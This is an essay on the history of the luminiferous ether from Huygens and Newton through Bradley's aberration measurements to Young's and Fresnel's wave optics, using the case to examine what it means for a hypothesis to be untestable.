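# The luminiferous ether, 1720s to 1887: a theory accepted before a decisive test, and what it shows about untestable hypotheses

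## What the ether was, and what it means to test a hypothesis

The luminiferous ether was an invisible substance that physicists once believed to fill all space, including the space inside matter such as glass. "Luminiferous" means light-bearing. Physicists thought light was a wave in the ether, much as sound is a wave in air. This was the standard view in the later nineteenth century. The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote in his *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article *Ether* (1878) that "there can be no doubt" that a material substance occupies the space between the planets and between the stars. Physicists today hold that no such substance exists.

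For a long time nobody could test the ether hypothesis. Whether physicists were wrong to hold it anyway depends on what "hold" and "could not test" mean. To hold a hypothesis may mean to work on it because it looks promising or to believe that it is true, and belief requires much more evidence than work does. "Could not test" is even less precise, because it covers several quite different situations, and the ether hypothesis was in more than one of them at different times.

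### Why a wave seemed to need a medium

The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens gave the classic argument, which he presented to the Academy of Science in Paris in 1678 and published in *Treatise on Light* (1690). He observed that rays of light from opposite directions cross without disturbing one another, so two people can look into each other's eyes at the same moment, whereas streams of arrows or shot would collide. He concluded that no matter travels from a lamp to the eye. Instead, a movement passes through the matter in between. In the same way, striking the first of a row of hard balls in contact makes the last one fly off while the others hardly stir.

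Huygens described shutting a sounding body in a glass vessel, resting it on cotton or feathers so that its tremors could not reach the glass, and pumping out the air. The sound disappears, but light crosses the vessel exactly as before. He concluded that air carries sound but not light, and that some other matter, which he called ethereal matter, must remain in the vessel after the air has gone.

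This is an excellent argument that air does not carry light, but Huygens's belief that light needs a carrier at all came from the comparison with sound and from his conviction that physics must explain everything by the motions of matter. The comparison was natural because every wave that anybody understood was a disturbance of some material, such as water, air or a stretched string. When the English physician Thomas Young revived the wave theory more than a century later, he assumed a medium from the start. Hypothesis I of his *On the Theory of Light and Colours* (1801) reads: "A luminiferous Ether pervades the Universe, rare and elastic in a high degree."

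### What happens when two beams meet

The best evidence that light is a wave came from interference, which Maxwell's article explains. An experimenter splits a beam of light from one source into two halves, sends them along different paths, and brings them together again on a screen. Either half alone lights the screen, but when both reach it, some places go dark.

The explanation turns on the wavelength, the distance from one crest to the next. Where the two paths are equal, or differ by a whole number of wavelengths, crest arrives with crest and the waves reinforce each other. Where they differ by half a wavelength, crest arrives with trough and the waves cancel. If each beam alone gives brightness I, and the paths differ by d, two equal beams of wavelength λ together give

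brightness = 4I cos²(πd/λ),

which is four times the brightness of one beam at the best places and zero at the worst. Since d changes steadily across the screen, the result is a row of bright and dark bands, or fringes. Young, in *Experiments and Calculations relative to physical Optics* (1803), traced the coloured bands beside shadows to this cause.

Fringes also make very small differences measurable. Lengthening one path by a wavelength moves every bright band to where its neighbour was, and lengthening it by a tenth of a wavelength moves the pattern by a tenth of a band. Physicists call this displacement a fringe shift. The wavelength of visible light is about half a thousandth of a millimetre, so a shift of a tenth of a band corresponds to a delay of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

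Maxwell reasoned from the dark bands in two steps. First, two bodies put together cannot annihilate each other, so light is not a substance. Second, light must therefore be a process going on in a substance, with the process in one beam exactly opposite to the process in the other. The first step is strong, but the second goes beyond the evidence. The dark bands show that something in light can reverse its sign, but not whether that something is a state of any material. On the modern view, the reversing quantities are electric and magnetic fields, which need no material to carry them.

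### Light in glass, and light on a moving earth

Light bends when it passes from air into water or glass, and the refractive index, written n, measures how strongly. In the wave theory, n is also the speed of light in empty space divided by its speed in the material. Water has an index of about 1.33, so light travels through it at about 225,000 kilometres per second instead of 300,000. In glass, with an index of about 1.5, light travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. The rival emission theory treated light as a stream of particles that were pulled towards the denser material and sped up on entering it, so n was the speed in the material divided by the speed in empty space. The two theories therefore disagreed about whether light travels faster in water or in air, and measuring the two speeds could settle the question.

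The earth's motion through the ether suggested another test. The earth moves round the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. If the ether stands still and light has a fixed speed through it, a beam that meets the earth head-on should pass at 300,030 kilometres per second and one that overtakes it at 299,970. Such effects are called first-order because they are proportional to v/c, the earth's speed divided by the speed of light.

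Nobody could time a one-way trip. Every practicable method on earth, Maxwell pointed out, timed light going out and coming back, and on a return trip the gain in one direction almost cancels the loss in the other. Over a distance L the time is

L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) = (2L/c) × 1/(1 − v²/c²),

which exceeds the ordinary time 2L/c by a fraction of only about v²/c². This is a second-order effect, one part in a hundred million. For a mirror 15 kilometres away it amounts to a millionth of a millionth of a second. Maxwell judged it "quite insensible". Nine years later Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had an instrument that could have shown it.

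### Four ways to lack a decisive test

Some hypotheses are untested only because nobody has used the available means to check them. Until 1846, for example, astronomers assumed that the sun had seven planets. Their telescopes could already show an eighth, but nobody had seen it and recognised it as a planet.

String theory, which describes elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings, cannot be tested with present instruments. The historian of science Helge Kragh reports in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts* (2017) that string theorists mostly accept that a theory must be tested by experiment. They concede that the experiments they need are unrealistic for now, but insist that these are possible in principle.

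Other claims are untestable in principle, because no possible observation bears on them. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré found one in ordinary mechanics, the rule that the centre of gravity of an isolated system moves in a straight line at constant speed. Strictly, the only isolated system is the whole universe. Observers can measure motion only relative to something else, and there is nothing outside the universe to measure it against.

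Plenty of evidence can also fit a hypothesis without settling whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and being aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or neglect at home may produce both. The correlation fits all three accounts equally well.

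Whether the ether hypothesis could be tested depends on the year and on which claim about the ether is meant. The claim that the earth moves through a stationary ether at 30 kilometres per second had consequences, though in 1878 Maxwell thought they were too small to detect in light's return trip. The claim that there is an ether had no consequences until someone specified what the ether does. Maxwell acknowledged this when he wrote that he used the word for the medium of light, "whatever it may be".

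Physicists nearly all agree that a theory must be testable, but Kragh calls their consensus partly rhetorical because they disagree about what testability requires. He lists eight questions that divide them, four of which matter for the ether. Two of these are whether a test must be possible now or only in principle, and whether indirect testing is enough. Kragh (2012) put the second question more sharply in an earlier version of the list, in *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History*. He asked whether, if a theory has made several successful predictions, the next may count as passed though nobody has checked it. Believers in the ether had to answer yes. Maxwell held that the evidence for the ether had grown with each newly discovered phenomenon of light, though none of those discoveries had detected the ether itself.

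Kragh also asks how early one may demand a test. A critic who insisted on one in 1690 would have rejected the ether, but by the 1880s there was an experiment to consider. His fourth question is how to weigh a missing test against other merits, above all explanatory power. Young addressed this in the opening sentence of his 1801 lecture, saying that hypotheses with no connection to observation were of very little use, but that simple principles that bring many scattered phenomena under one law were of considerable importance.

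### A failed prediction and its many suspects

Even when an experiment is possible, it rarely tests one hypothesis alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), in the chapter *Physical Theory and Experiment*. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist has to add assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. If the hypothesis H and the assumptions A, B and C together imply a result, and the result does not appear, it follows only that at least one of the four is false, and the physicist has to choose which to reject.

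Astronomers made that choice twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's mechanics, they kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and so found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. But Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's mechanics, which Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced.

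Duhem's own example was the speed of light in water. In 1850 the French physicist Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory required, and many took this to refute the emission theory. Duhem argued that the experiment refuted only the combination of two claims, that light consists of particles and that materials act on those particles in the way Newton had supposed. Physicists who cared enough to keep the first claim could have changed the second. Quantum theory has since supported Duhem's view, since it gives light a particle aspect that Foucault's result does not contradict.

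Refuting one theory also does not prove its rival unless the two are the only possibilities, and physicists can never be sure they have listed them all. Duhem asked whether light had to be either particles or waves in a medium, or could be something else. His question applies to the ether because the case for it rested partly on the failure of the particle theory.

Duhem thought the choice was guided by "good sense", a trained judgement that logic cannot replace. Jean-Baptiste Biot, the emission theory's most stubborn defender in France, patched it for years and gave up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not compel him to stop, but in Duhem's view holding out any longer would have been unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that good sense could not have told Neptune from Vulcan in advance. That is true, but astronomers did not have to rely on it for long, because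 they could look for an extra planet with a telescope, a test separate from the orbits it was meant to explain. A hypothesis added to save a theory is worth much more when other observations can check it than when it only removes the conflict with the evidence.

Duhem applied the same reasoning to claims that are untestable in principle, such as the one about the universe's centre of gravity. No experiment can refute such a claim in isolation, but if the theory built on it fails badly enough, physicists may abandon the whole theory, including the claim.

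A test of the earth's motion through the ether depended on a set of assumptions: that the ether exists, that the apparatus keeps its shape as it moves, and that the earth does not carry the ether along. Maxwell saw that the last assumption was an open question. He asked whether moving bodies take their ether with them or whether it streams through them like sea water through the meshes of a towed net.

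### Was it 150 years?

The English astronomer James Bradley measured a yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars in the late 1720s, roughly 150 years before Michelson and Morley made their measurement in 1887. That interval is not how long people believed in the ether, although writers sometimes summarize its history as 150 years of untested belief ended by one experiment.

| Date | Event | Distance from 1887 |
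|---|---|---|
| 1690 | Huygens publishes his wave theory, with an ether | 197 years before |
| Late 1720s | Bradley makes the first measurement that bears on the ether | about 160 years before |
| 1801 | Young revives the wave theory | 86 years before |
| 1830s | Most physicists come to accept waves in an ether | about 50 years before |
| 1850 | Foucault finds light slower in water than in air | 37 years before |
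| 1887 | Michelson and Morley find no effect of the expected size | – |
| 1905 | Einstein publishes special relativity, which does without an ether | 18 years after |

The idea of the ether is older than Bradley, who explained the shift with particles of light and needed no ether. In the Science Friday radio interview *Revisiting a once great scientific idea*, the historian David Kaiser dates the luminiferous ether to the early 1800s. Huygens had the idea earlier, but Kaiser's date is fair for its entry into serious physics. Physicists took longer to accept it. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell wrote in *Epoch of Young and Fresnel* that Young's theory "for a long time, made few proselytes".

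No single year marks the shift from the particle theory of light to the wave theory. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that the two theories were equally well supported until the white spot experiment of about 1819, which showed a bright point in the middle of a disc's shadow. Kragh cites the philosopher Larry Laudan's view that belief in particles of light was irrational after 1840. Kragh thinks this case is too easy, and asks whether the belief was still rational in the late 1820s, when there were able physicists on both sides.

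The end date is also uncertain. Other scientists who were sure that the ether existed kept looking for it after 1887, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Searching for Light's "Ether"*, and physicists did not begin to accept that there was no ether until after Einstein's 1905 paper. General belief in the ether therefore lasted roughly 75 years, from about 1830, and Maxwell and others ran experiments on it during that time. For most of the century before 1830, the prevailing attitude was what Maxwell called a "horror of aethers".

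## 1717 to 1800: a speculation few relied on

Eighteenth-century physicists inherited the idea of a space-filling matter from Descartes and Huygens. René Descartes, writing in the 1630s and 1640s, reached it by pure argument. He thought empty space was a contradiction, so if God took all the air out of a room and put nothing in its place, the walls would have to meet. In his system, small round particles fill the heavens, whirl round the sun and carry the planets with them, and light is a pressure that the sun exerts through these particles. Torretti (2007) remarks in *Getting rid of the Ether* that Descartes had no empirical evidence for this matter. Huygens's version of 1690, which treated light as waves that take time to cross the ether, had more support, since light passes through a vessel emptied of air.

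### Newton's queries

Isaac Newton designed much of the second book of his *Principia* (1687) to prove that Descartes's whirlpools could not produce the motions of the planets. Yet he thought about ethers of his own on and off for more than forty years, from an essay of 1675 to the second edition of *Opticks* (1718), his book on light. For that edition he wrote a set of numbered queries about an ether. In its preface, dated July 1717, he explained that he had put the cause of gravity as a question "because I am not yet satisfied about it for want of Experiments".

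Newton did have an experiment for heat, which he described in *The Third Book of Opticks*. The experiment was to hang a thermometer in each of two tall glass vessels, pump the air out of one, and carry both from a cold place into a warm one. The thermometer in the vacuum warms as much as the other and almost as soon. Newton asked whether the vibrations of "a much subtiler Medium than Air" had carried the heat across. This repeats Huygens's argument about light and has the same gap, since physicists now say that infrared radiation carries the heat.

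Newton thought that light probably consisted of very small bodies steered by the ether, rather than of vibrations in the ether itself. He suggested that a ray striking a surface sets the ether vibrating, as a stone does a pond. These vibrations overtake the ray and alternately speed it up and slow it down, so that it tends to pass through the next surface at some moments and bounce off it at others. He hoped this would explain the coloured rings in thin films. He attributed refraction to differences in the ether's density. If the ether is thinner inside glass than in empty space, and light always moves away from denser ether, then a ray leaving glass at a slant will bend back towards the glass.

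He used the same idea for gravity. Suppose the ether is thin inside the sun, a little denser at its surface, and keeps getting denser out to Saturn and beyond. If every body tends to move from denser ether to thinner, the planets will tend to move towards the sun.

Newton also worked out how stiff and thin such an ether would have to be. The speed of a wave in an elastic medium varies as the square root of the ratio of its elasticity to its density. Light travels about 700,000 times as fast as sound, and the ether's vibrations had to travel faster than light. The ratio of elasticity to density therefore had to be more than 700,000 × 700,000, or 490 billion, times as great in the ether as in air. Newton supposed that the ether was 700,000 times as elastic as air and 700,000 times as thin. It would then resist a moving body about 600 million times less than water does, and would scarcely alter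 the motions of the planets in ten thousand years.

The speed of light set a minimum for the product of the two factors, but nothing Newton had measured fixed how to divide it between them. He could therefore make the ether as thin as the planets' motions required, and his only test, looking for a drag on the planets, could not detect an ether that thin.

### Why Newton did not commit himself

Newton wrote in the queries to the *Opticks*, "I do not know what this Æther is", and he ended the book with a rule: "Hypotheses are not to be regarded in experimental Philosophy." By a hypothesis he meant a claim not drawn from the phenomena. He had applied the rule to gravity in the *Principia*, where he gave the law of the force, admitted that he could not find its cause, and declined to invent one. Torretti reads that passage as a gibe at the followers of Descartes, who did invent causes. Newton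 required a cause to be true, but Descartes had defended inventing causes by arguing that his hypotheses, even if false, would be as useful as the truth as long as all their consequences agreed with experience.

The physics was also in doubt. In *Taking up space* (2024), the philosopher Ioannis Votsis discusses the historian Léon Rosenfeld's point that an ether thin enough to let the planets pass was a doubtful explanation of what pushes them. Votsis wonders whether this is why Newton never committed himself to the theory. He adds that the theory reintroduces the problem it was meant to solve. Newton wanted a mechanism for gravity because he disliked the idea of bodies acting on each other across empty space, but the particles of his ether repel one another without touching, which is the same kind of action on a smaller scale.

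Newton thought the observations were against light being a wave in a medium. Water waves spread into the still water behind an obstacle, and people can hear a cannon from behind a hill, but a star disappears when a planet passes in front of it. Newton knew that light bends a little at edges. He had measured the shadow of a human hair 1/280 of an inch thick and found it 1/60 of an inch wide at a distance of four inches, more than four times the width of the hair. But the light seemed to bend away from the shadow, whereas a wave should bend into it.

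His other objection came from Iceland crystal, a transparent mineral that splits a beam of light in two. One beam refracts by the ordinary rule and the other by an unusual one. If both then pass through a second crystal with the same orientation, each refracts as before. If the second crystal is given a quarter turn, each beam refracts by the other's rule. Newton concluded that a ray of light has sides, which a pressure wave such as sound does not. Huygens had admitted that he could not explain the effect.

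In 1717 the wave theory was already testable, and as far as anyone could then tell, its predictions about shadows and crystals were wrong. Wave theorists had no good answer to either objection until the nineteenth century.

### A star that moved the wrong way

Astronomers made the first measurement that bore on the earth's motion through an ether while they were looking for parallax. This is the small shift that a nearby star should show if the earth goes round the sun, just as a raised finger shifts against the wall when viewed with one eye and then the other. Astronomers had looked for it since Copernicus, and the English scientist Robert Hooke had published observations of it for Gamma Draconis, a star that passes almost directly overhead in London. In 1725 Samuel Molyneux, a rich amateur astronomer, set up a telescope 24½ feet long at his house in Kew to check Hooke's result, and James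 Bradley joined him.

Bradley described the observations to the astronomer Edmond Halley in *A Letter from the Reverend Mr. James Bradley Savilian Professor of Astronomy*. Bradley and Samuel Molyneux recorded the star's position on 3 December 1725 and again on the 5th, 11th and 12th. It had not moved, and because parallax should have shifted it very little at that season, they saw no need to continue. Bradley looked again on 17 December, chiefly out of curiosity, and found the star slightly farther south. On the 20th it was farther south still, which was the wrong direction for parallax.

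By early March the star had moved 20 arcseconds south (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). It then moved north, passing its December position in June and reaching its northern limit in September, 39 arcseconds from its March position. By December it was back where it had started. Parallax depends on the earth's position, and for this star it would have put the extremes in December and June, three months earlier than they occurred.

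Bradley and Molyneux first suspected the telescope, but a faulty instrument would not shift regularly and return to its starting point after exactly a year. They then considered a wobble of the earth's axis. This would have shifted a second star, almost opposite Gamma Draconis in the sky, by the same amount, but that star moved only about half as far. Molyneux's telescope could hardly turn away from the vertical, so in August 1727 Bradley put up his own at Wanstead. It was half as long but could reach more than two hundred catalogued stars, and he followed a number of them for a year. He considered and rejected a change in the direction of the plumb line, and then refraction in the air.

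Bradley is said to have thought of his explanation on a boat on the Thames, when he saw the pennant at the masthead swing round as the boat changed course, although the wind had not changed. Galileo Unbound's *The Aberration of Starlight* tells the story but warns that it may be apocryphal, and Bradley did not mention a boat in his letter.

He described there a narrow tube through which a particle of light from a star directly overhead must pass without touching the sides. If the tube is at rest, it must point straight up. If it is moving sideways, its lower end moves on while the particle is falling, so it must lean forward just enough to keep the particle inside. The observer sees the star in the direction of the tube, a little ahead of its true place. In the time that light takes to come down Bradley's own 12½-foot telescope, the earth carries the instrument forward by about four-tenths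 of a millimetre.

For a star at right angles to the motion, the angle of lean θ depends only on the earth's speed v and the speed of light c:

tan θ = v/c = 30 / 300,000 = 1/10,000.

The tangent of so small an angle nearly equals the angle in radians, and a radian is 206,265 arcseconds, so θ is about 20.6 arcseconds. Six months later the earth is moving in the opposite direction and the star appears shifted the other way, for a total swing of about 41 arcseconds. The swing depends on the earth's direction of motion, not its position, so the extremes came a quarter of a year away from those parallax would produce. Astronomers call the effect aberration.

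Bradley ran the calculation backwards, since he knew the angle and not the speed. Gamma Draconis is not quite at right angles to the whole of the earth's orbit. He corrected for this, and the 39 arcseconds became 40.4. Half of that is 20.2, which makes light 10,210 times as fast as the earth. The earth travels 2π times its distance from the sun in a year, so light covers that distance once in

1 year / (2π × 10,210) = 492 seconds,

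or 8 minutes 12 seconds. The modern figure is 8 minutes 19 seconds. Other astronomers had already estimated the same time from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Their figures ranged from 7 to 11 minutes, and Bradley's fell between them.

Bradley had good reason to trust the result. He worked out the corrected swing for eight stars, bright and faint, and every one came to between 40 and 41 arcseconds. Of more than seventy observations of Gamma Draconis in one year, only one was more than 2 arcseconds from the calculated position, and he had marked it as doubtful because of cloud. He found no parallax, and because he believed he would have noticed even a single arcsecond of it, he concluded that the star was more than 400,000 times as far away as the sun. He had still found evidence that the earth moves, which was the purpose of the search for parallax.

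### Why aberration suited particles

Bradley explained stellar aberration using a "Particle of Light" and did not mention an ether. On the emission theory, his explanation does not need one. The telescope's motion does not change the path of a particle that has left a star, and the tilt of the telescope follows from the speeds of the particle and the telescope.

To explain aberration, the wave theory also needs an assumption about the ether. If the ether inside the telescope moved with it, as the air in a closed carriage moves with the carriage, a wave entering at the top would move sideways with the tube, and on the simplest reckoning nobody would have to tilt the telescope. The ether therefore had to stay behind while the telescope, the air and the solid earth moved through it. This is strange behavior for a material, and it implies the stream of ether past the earth that experimenters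 would later look for. Any theory of the ether had to account for Bradley's measurement first, and in the nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel and George Stokes tried to reconcile aberration with the results of experiments on the ground. Fresnel proposed that moving bodies partly carry light along, and Stokes proposed that the earth carries the ether with it.

Bradley also found that the swing was the same for all his stars, and inferred that light from all of them travels at the same speed. This favored the wave theory, because a wave's speed depends on the medium and not on the source, whereas particles might leave different stars at different speeds. Bradley did not draw that conclusion, and the emission theory was still credited with explaining aberration.

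### Objections to invisible fluids

Even before Newton published his queries, critics had complained that an ether could not be detected. Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of the *Principia*, argued in his 1713 preface that nobody could tell a fluid too subtle to resist anything from empty space, so the dispute with people who filled space with such a fluid was about "the names of things and not their natures". Together with Newton's argument about the planets, this left believers in an ether very little room. The motions of the comets refuted a dense ether, and it was hard to say how an ether thin enough to escape refutation differed from nothing. Newton's own ether just about avoided both objections, because it was supposed to affect heat, light and gravity.

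Later critics made fun of those effects. The article *Æther* in the first edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (1771) defined ether as "an imaginary fluid" and reported that philosophers generally regarded Newton's use of it as "the foible of a great man". Earlier writers could not agree on properties as basic as its density. The Frenchman Perrault had said it was 7,200 times thinner than air, and Hooke had said it was denser than gold.

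The *Britannica* writer was attacking a recent dissertation on the heat of animals, which had ruled out fermentation and the motion of the body's fluids as causes and concluded that the cause must lie in an ether in the nerves. He answered that ruling out some causes proves nothing about another unless the list of possible causes is complete. Duhem made the same point about waves and particles in 1906. The writer also complained that the ether could explain anything. "It is impossible to gravel an ætherial philosopher", he wrote, where "gravel" means to stump. The dissertation had one variety of ether for magnets, one for plants, one for acids and one for nerves, and it added another whenever two bodies behaved differently. If animals and vegetables shared the same ether, the writer remarked, men might take root and trees run about the fields.

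In France, Diderot's *Encyclopédie* made the same charge in milder terms, saying that physicists feel free to imagine the ether as they like because nobody can perceive it. The English chemist Joseph Priestley, in *The History and Present State of Electricity* (1775), observed that when an agent is invisible "every philosopher is at liberty to make it whatever he pleases". Priestley probably had electrical fluids in mind, since the remark comes from the part of the book about theories of electricity, though Torretti quotes it as a verdict on the ether. Most of these critics were discussing the general-purpose fluids that writers used to explain gravity, nerves, magnets and sparks, rather than light, but the ether of the wave theory lost credibility by association.

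Georges-Louis LeSage of Geneva explained gravity by tiny particles that fly through space in every direction. Two bodies shield each other from some of the particles, so the rest push them together. In 1784 he complained that physicists were prejudiced against the very possibility of establishing his "imperceptible agents", and announced that he would hold back his writings on them. Torretti presents this as a decision to stop publishing, but LeSage said he would wait "still for some time".

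In the eighteenth century the ether had passed no test and had few adherents, and its critics cited the lack of a test as the reason. The philosopher Larry Laudan argues in *Waves, Particles, Independent Tests and the Limits of Inductivism* that empiricists who would not admit imperceptible fluids were bound to oppose the wave theory of light too, and that such theories could not win wide acceptance until scientists became more willing to judge a hypothesis by what it explained and predicted. The critics also applied this rule unevenly. Nobody had detected particles of light either, and, as Torretti notes, the French physicists who still resisted waves in the early nineteenth century had no objection to caloric, an invisible, weightless fluid that was supposed to be heat.

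The most eminent dissenter was the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler. His *Nova theoria lucis et colorum* (1746) treated light as vibrations of an ether, as sound is of air, and colour as the counterpart of pitch. Newton had argued that the heavens must be empty for the planets to move freely. Euler turned this argument against him, because Newton's own theory filled the heavens with streams of particles from the sun and every star. Euler asked why these particles did not obstruct the planets or collide where their paths crossed, and why the sun did not waste away. His theory found a following, chiefly in Germany. But an emission theorist could meet his objections by making the particles smaller, much as Newton had made his ether thinner. Comparing the speeds of light in water and in air would have counted against one theory or the other, but nobody in Euler's day could do it.

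## 1801 to 1850: wave optics makes the ether respectable

Thomas Young based much of his case for light waves on measurements by Newton, whose authority was the main obstacle to its acceptance. Newton had pressed a curved glass against a flat one and worked out the thickness of the air film between them where each colour appeared. Young supposed that light reflected from the top of the film overlaps with light reflected from the bottom, which has travelled farther, so the thickness determines which colours reinforce and which cancel. From Newton's thicknesses he calculated wavelengths of 0.0000266 of an inch for the extreme red and 0.0000167 for the extreme violet, or about 676 and 424 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Modern textbooks put the limits of visible light at roughly 700 and 400.

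He added an experiment of his own with a piece of glass ruled with parallel lines, 500 to the inch. Under a microscope, each line was at least two scratches close together. As he turned the glass in sunlight, one scratch sank below the other, and light reflected from the lower scratch travelled farther, by an amount proportional to the sine of the angle. He saw the brightest red at 10¼, 20¼, 32 and 45 degrees. The sines of those angles are very nearly in the ratio 1:2:3:4, as they should be if each step adds one wavelength of red light to the extra distance.

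Young gave his best-known demonstration in 1803. He let a thin beam of sunlight into a room and held in it a slip of card about a thirtieth of an inch wide. The card's shadow contained light and dark bands, and its middle was always white. When he blocked the light passing one edge of the card with a small screen, all the bands inside the shadow vanished, though light from the other edge still reached the same place. The bands therefore needed light from both edges, and not just more light, because they remained when he left both edges open and cut the intensity to a tenth or a twentieth.

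From the positions of such bands he worked out how much farther one portion of light had travelled than the other where the brightest light disappeared. He got 0.0000127 of an inch, against 0.0000112 from Newton's films, and thought the difference of about an eighth small enough to attribute both effects to the same cause. From Newton's finding that the intervals are shorter in denser materials, he also concluded that light must travel more slowly there, since the same number of waves has to fit into a shorter length. The emission theory required light to travel faster in denser materials, and nobody could test the two predictions for another 47 years.

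Young was careful to say that none of this reasoning used a general hypothesis about what light is. He brought in waves only at the end, by comparison with sound. Whewell quotes Young's remark that, whatever people thought of the theory, "we have got a simple and general law". A physicist could accept the law of interference without accepting the ether.

In his 1801 lecture, Young supposed that matter attracts ether, so that ether collects inside bodies and for a small distance around them. By his 1803 lecture he saw no reason to suppose such a layer around bodies, and stellar aberration inclined him to think that the ether passes through matter "as freely perhaps as the wind passes through a grove of trees".

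### Why Young persuaded so few

Young tried to forestall objections from Newton's admirers by printing his own hypotheses beside passages from Newton in favour of an ether, but this did not work. The lawyer Henry Brougham attacked him in the *Edinburgh Review*, and Young replied that adherents of Newton's theory should explain the experiments or "refrain at least from idle declamation". Torretti describes strong resistance in France too, where opponents invoked Newton and the particle theory of light.

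Physicists had reasons besides deference to doubt Young's wave theory. Young answered Newton's objection about shadows by guessing, from an analogy with air, that the ether is far more elastic and its waves therefore bend far less. He could not explain the double refraction of Iceland crystal, and he predicted that it would probably long remain unexplained by any theory. His law covered the fringes, but the emission theory was producing results with crystals. Jean-Baptiste Biot explained the colours of polarized light in crystals by supposing that the particles of light rock back and forth as they pass through, and Whewell reports that one of Biot's memoirs filled the Paris Academy's entire volume for 1812. The English astronomer John Herschel corrected this theory in 1819 and, as Whewell quotes him, declared it "relieved from every difficulty".

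### Fresnel adds up the wave

Augustin Fresnel, a French civil engineer, reached similar views several years after Young. At first both men thought the bands outside a shadow came from only two portions of light, one passing straight by the object and one reflected from its edge. Fresnel gave this up because it failed for a narrow slit. Where the path from one side of the slit is a whole wavelength longer than the path from the other, light from the edges alone would meet crest to crest and be bright, but Fresnel found darkness there.

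His new theory explained why. Every point of a wave front acts as a source of new waves, and the light anywhere further on is the sum of these waves, with crests counted as positive and troughs as negative. Huygens had proposed the new sources, and Fresnel added the summing. Each point in one half of the slit has a partner in the other half whose light travels half a wavelength farther, so the light from every pair cancels.

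Fresnel also calculated the pattern for a slit with a lens in front of it. He predicted equally spaced dark bands, except that the gap between the two nearest the middle, one on each side, would be twice as wide as the rest. He measured the bands and found this "thoroughly confirmed", according to the English translation of his memoir in Superphysics' *The Wave Theory of Light*.

He submitted the full theory to the Paris Academy of Sciences on 29 July 1818, for a prize on diffraction, the bending of light at edges. There were only two entries. The wording of the question favoured the emission theory, which held that light consists of particles. *Energy flow lines and the spot of Poisson-Arago* quotes the question as asking entrants to deduce "the movements of the rays" as they pass near bodies. Three of the judges, Laplace, Biot and Siméon Denis Poisson, also preferred the emission theory.

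### The spot in the middle of the shadow

Poisson applied Fresnel's formulas to the shadow of a small round disc and found that its exact centre should be as bright as if the disc were not there. He thought this refuted the theory, according to *Reproducing the Fresnel-Arago experiment to illustrate physical optics* (Wenger, Rogez and colleagues, 2020). François Arago, another of the judges, tried the experiment and saw the bright spot.

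Part of the reason is that every point on the rim of the disc is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so light from all round the rim arrives there in step. Elsewhere in the shadow the distances differ and the contributions largely cancel.

To find how bright the centre is, Fresnel divided the wave front into rings round the disc's axis. He chose them so that light from each ring travels half a wavelength farther to the centre of the shadow than light from the ring inside it. Neighbouring rings then oppose each other. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the strengths of their contributions, the total with no disc in the way is

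a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄ + … ≈ a₁/2.

The sum comes to half the first term because each later ring cancels against half of the ring before it and half of the ring after it, and the outermost rings send almost no light at such steep angles. If a disc covers the first two rings, the sum starts at a₃ and comes to about a₃/2. Since a₃ is almost equal to a₁, the centre is about as bright as before.

A disc 2 millimetres across, one metre from the wall, is the right size for this. The centre of the shadow is farther from the disc's rim than from its middle by (1 mm)²/(2 × 1 m), or 0.0005 millimetres. That is one wavelength of blue-green light, so the disc covers exactly two rings.

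People do not see the spot in ordinary shadows because lamps and the sun are too wide. Each part of the sun would make its own spot in a slightly different place, and on a wall a metre away these spots would spread over about 9 millimetres and blur until they were invisible. The spot is easy to produce with a narrow light source. Wenger and colleagues used a small red laser and dots of black paint on a microscope slide.

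The record does not support the common story that the wave theory won on the day the spot appeared, or Torretti's claim that its French opponents all accepted it then, along with the ether. Arago's report, as reprinted in *Arago spot*, covers Poisson's deduction and the test in two bracketed sentences. Wenger and colleagues note that the report praised how accurately theory matched experiment and used the word "wave" only once. The Académie des sciences mentions that some historians consider the story embellished. Biot certainly did not convert, and the Academy did not print Fresnel's memoir until 1826. Whewell records that in December of that year the Imperial Academy in St Petersburg offered a prize for clearing the wave theory of the objections that people had made to it "with justice".

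The spot was still good evidence, because Fresnel had not built his theory to fit it and the emission theory gave no reason to expect light there. The astronomers Joseph-Nicolas Delisle and Giacomo Maraldi had seen such a spot a century earlier, but nobody had made use of their observations. The spot supported Fresnel's method of adding waves, which is separate from the claim that the waves travel in a medium.

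### Why the waves had to be sideways

Sound is a longitudinal wave, meaning that the air moves back and forth along the direction the sound travels. Such a wave looks the same from every side. Polarized light does not, as Newton had seen when he concluded that a ray has sides. In a transverse wave, such as one on a rope, the motion is across the direction of travel. Such a wave can have sides because the rope may move up and down or left and right.

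Fresnel and Arago found the decisive evidence by repeating the interference experiment with polarized beams. The usual fringes appeared when both beams had the same polarization. When the beams were polarized at right angles to each other, the fringes vanished and the light was even.

The absence of fringes follows if light vibrates across the ray. Two vibrations of strengths a and b along the same line combine to give a brightness between (a + b)² and (a − b)², depending on whether they are in step. If they are at right angles, they add like the sides of a right-angled triangle, and over a full vibration the brightness is a² + b² whether they are in step or not. If any part of the motion ran along the ray, that part would have the same direction in both beams and would still produce faint fringes. Since there were none, the vibration had to be entirely across the ray.

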